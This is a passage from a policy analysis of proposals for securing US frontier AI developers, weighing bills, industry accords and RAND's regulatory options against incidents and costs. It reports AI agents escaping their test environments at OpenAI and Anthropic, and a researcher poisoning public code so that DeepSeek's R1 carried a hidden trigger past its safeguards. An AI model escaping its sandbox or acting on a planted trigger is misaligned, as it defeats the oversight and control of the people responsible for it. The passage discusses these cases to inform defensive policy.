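| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A licence before any release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Tests before internal use; liability for unintended harm to third parties |

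All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a large change since June. But as Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills focus on what a model can do and whether a company may use or release it, not on how well the company guards the weights. Congress also has little time to pass them, because any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

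The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, asked for something closer to RAND's strictest option. In May 2026 Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, urged Congress to order minimum security standards for all large developers within months. The standards would cover staff, data centres, training data and checks for tampering. They want them for commercial and military reasons as much as for protection, because they think agencies and companies hold back from using AI agents they don't trust.

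The paper is advocacy, and some of its claims go beyond its evidence. Citing Gladstone's founders, it reports a belief that foreign agents have penetrated every frontier developer, and it treats Chinese researchers as having little choice but to serve Beijing. The case for standards doesn't need either claim. The paper is more useful on the gap in existing law. The 2026 defence authorisation act directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers, but it sets no firm timetable and doesn't cover developers that don't sell to the Pentagon.

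Mandatory incident reporting, which Satya Thallam suggested after the summer's escapes, has the widest support. OpenAI's blueprint, the Great American AI Act and RAND's strictest option all include it, and PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a separate bill on reporting dangerous capabilities. Agreement on the principle may not last once someone has to define an incident. Khan notes that Congress ordered reporting of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later officials had still not settled which attacks must be reported.

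The Trump administration prefers self-regulation for now, though the September 2026 accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The arrangement resembles RAND's industry certification without the shared standard or the threat of losing a certificate.

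### Matching the remedies to the failures

The table applies RAND's options, and a stand-alone duty to report incidents, to five kinds of failure. The entries are judgements about what each measure would probably have done if run competently.

| Failure | Binding standards | Federal authorisation | Industry certification | Voluntary cooperation | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden recorder | Prevent, but only if the rules cover offices | Little | Little | Little | Reveal |
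| Contractor's misused access | Shorten, perhaps prevent | Shorten, if agencies buy the model | Perhaps shorten | Little | Reveal |
| Stolen copy of the weights | Prevent most thefts; delay a state | The same, for models that agencies buy | Prevent careless losses | Perhaps reveal | Reveal, if the company notices |
| Sabotaged training run | Shorten crude sabotage; may miss subtle changes | The same, for models that agencies buy | Perhaps shorten crude sabotage | Find weak points | Reveal, if the company notices |
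| Agent leaves its test | Prevent simple escapes; shorten others | Little, for unreleased models | Prevent simple escapes | Find weak points | Reveal, and help others prevent repeats |

The recorder is the hardest case for every kind of oversight. OpenAI had already barred the engineer from the conference room, and a locked door with a badge reader might have enforced that rule. An inspector would require such a lock only if the rules covered rooms where people discuss research, and RAND's sketch mainly covers models. Extending the rules to every such room would regulate ordinary office life for a fairly small gain.

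Rules could do more about the incident in which outsiders used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Expiring permissions, two-factor authentication and alerts about unfamiliar users are routine measures, and an auditor can check all of them. Nobody has published how the group got in, so these measures might not have kept it out, but they would have made it harder to keep access for long.

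The case for binding standards is strongest for the theft of model weights. Companies have too little incentive to prevent the harm that theft causes outsiders. Inspectors can also see the useful measures, such as limits on copies and outgoing data, and testers can try to defeat them.

Federal authorisation is voluntary, but it could still protect weights widely. If a company sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public, it can't secure the Pentagon's weights without also securing every other copy. The company could avoid this by selling the government an older model or by no longer selling to it. Through voluntary cooperation, a spy agency might be able to warn a company that a foreign government has a copy of its weights before the company finds out, which no inspection could do.

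Procurement conditions suit the problem of sabotage quite well, because a corrupted model could harm the agency that buys it. A senior Pentagon official has named model poisoning as a concern. Crovitz and colleagues describe a real case in which a researcher working alone planted text in public code repositories, which the Chinese company DeepSeek later collected and used to train its R1 model. This gave the researcher a hidden trigger for getting past the finished model's safeguards. Rules on tracing and screening data would make this harder, but inspectors still could not certify that a model is clean, because nobody has a reliable test for that.

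The escaped agents are the clearest example of the value of reporting. If OpenAI had been required to tell a regulator about the first warning signs in late May, and the regulator had warned other developers, those developers could have checked their test environments about eight weeks before the announcement that prompted Anthropic's search.

How well a reporting requirement works depends largely on what triggers a report. OpenAI's staff did not think the 27 June alert was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have thought it serious enough to report within 72 hours either. RAND's quarterly summaries would include flagged anomalies, but a summary for April to June would probably have arrived too late to prevent a breach in July.

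Binding standards would have helped by requiring someone to confirm that a test is sealed before it starts and giving someone clear authority to stop it. These requirements would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, in which the internet connection was open, but might only have shortened OpenAI's, which began with an unknown software flaw. RAND's tiers depend on training compute, so they would also cover a model that the company never releases, which rules tied to sale or release may miss.

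### What oversight would cost

Security rules may slow American developers while foreign rivals carry on. Whether the rules protect a developer's lead depends on both how much they slow research and how much they reduce the risk of theft, so the usual reply that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it is incomplete. Suppose a developer leads a foreign rival by six months and faces a 20% chance each year of a theft that wipes out the lead. Rules that halve that chance save 0.6 months of lead a year on average. If the same rules slow research by 10%, the developer loses 1.2 months a year. With these invented figures, the rules produce a net gain only if they slow research by less than 5%.

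The sum leaves out the harm a thief could do to everyone else, which is the main reason for having rules. It still gives a reason to begin with controls that take little of researchers' time, such as approval for each new copy of the weights, which affects a few people occasionally. Moving all research onto an isolated network affects every researcher every day.

Large companies can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the security rules for defence work a serious barrier. Khan compares audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. This concern matters less for companies at the very top, since one that can pay close to $1 billion for a training run can afford a security team. It is valid for companies in the lower tiers,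 and the simplest answer is to drop RAND's bottom tier and keep the middle tier's requirements light.

Companies may also do the minimum that satisfies an inspector, as some hospitals appear to have done. Mitch and colleagues expect this to happen more under government rules than under rules that the industry helped to write. Penetration tests are the best defence, because a company can fake its answers on a form about copying limits much more easily than the result of a test in which someone with an employee's password tries to take the weights. The tests must be unannounced, or the company will prepare for little beyond the test.

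Rules become outdated, and compute thresholds do so especially quickly. A board that can change the threshold without a new Act would help. But Khan points out that an American regulator has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before it can revise binding rules. This process is slow, but it also protects companies from arbitrary changes. Even the first rules may come late, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. The least bad arrangement is probably to write lasting goals into the law and leave the list of controls to the regulator.

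Expertise is scarcer than money. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Sixty inspectors at a generous $500,000 each would cost $30 million, so the budget could support a serious inspectorate. It would be harder to find sixty people who understand both training clusters and espionage, and most of them work for the AI companies. Hiring them creates a revolving door, and some will go easy on a future employer. Khan suggests recusal rules and cooling-off periods, though strict ones would discourage the people the regulator needs.

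A regulator that collects every developer's security plan, scan results and penetration-test reports would hold the information needed to steal from all of them. The NSA, which might do the testing, lost a large collection of its own secrets to Edward Snowden. This risk is a strong objection to RAND's design, under which companies regularly submit their vulnerability scan results. Inspectors could read most of these documents at the company and take away only their conclusions. The regulator would then know less between visits, but the reduced risk seems worth it. The SAFE AI Act proposes stationing government evaluators inside the companies, where they would need the same limits on access as anyone else.

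Tighter security could also shut out independent researchers, who have found many of the known problems with AI models. Some methods of studying a model's internal workings require access to the weights. A rule could protect researchers' access by letting them run approved experiments through a restricted interface and by requiring companies to explain refusals. Without such a rule, a company could turn away a critic and cite security as the reason.

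Finally, a government that can stop a company's training runs has power over what may become the most important technology in the economy, and could use that power to favour an ally or punish an opponent. Crovitz and colleagues cite a March 2026 Reuters report that the Pentagon had told Anthropic the company was a supply-chain risk, which shows how much a government can already do to a developer as its customer. RAND's Senate-confirmed board offers some protection, but a president's allies could fill it. Narrow legal grounds for a suspension and a quick appeal to a court would constrain the regulator more reliably. The danger is greatest under licensing, because the company needs approval before it can act. An inspector who has to prove a specific fault has much less room for favouritism.
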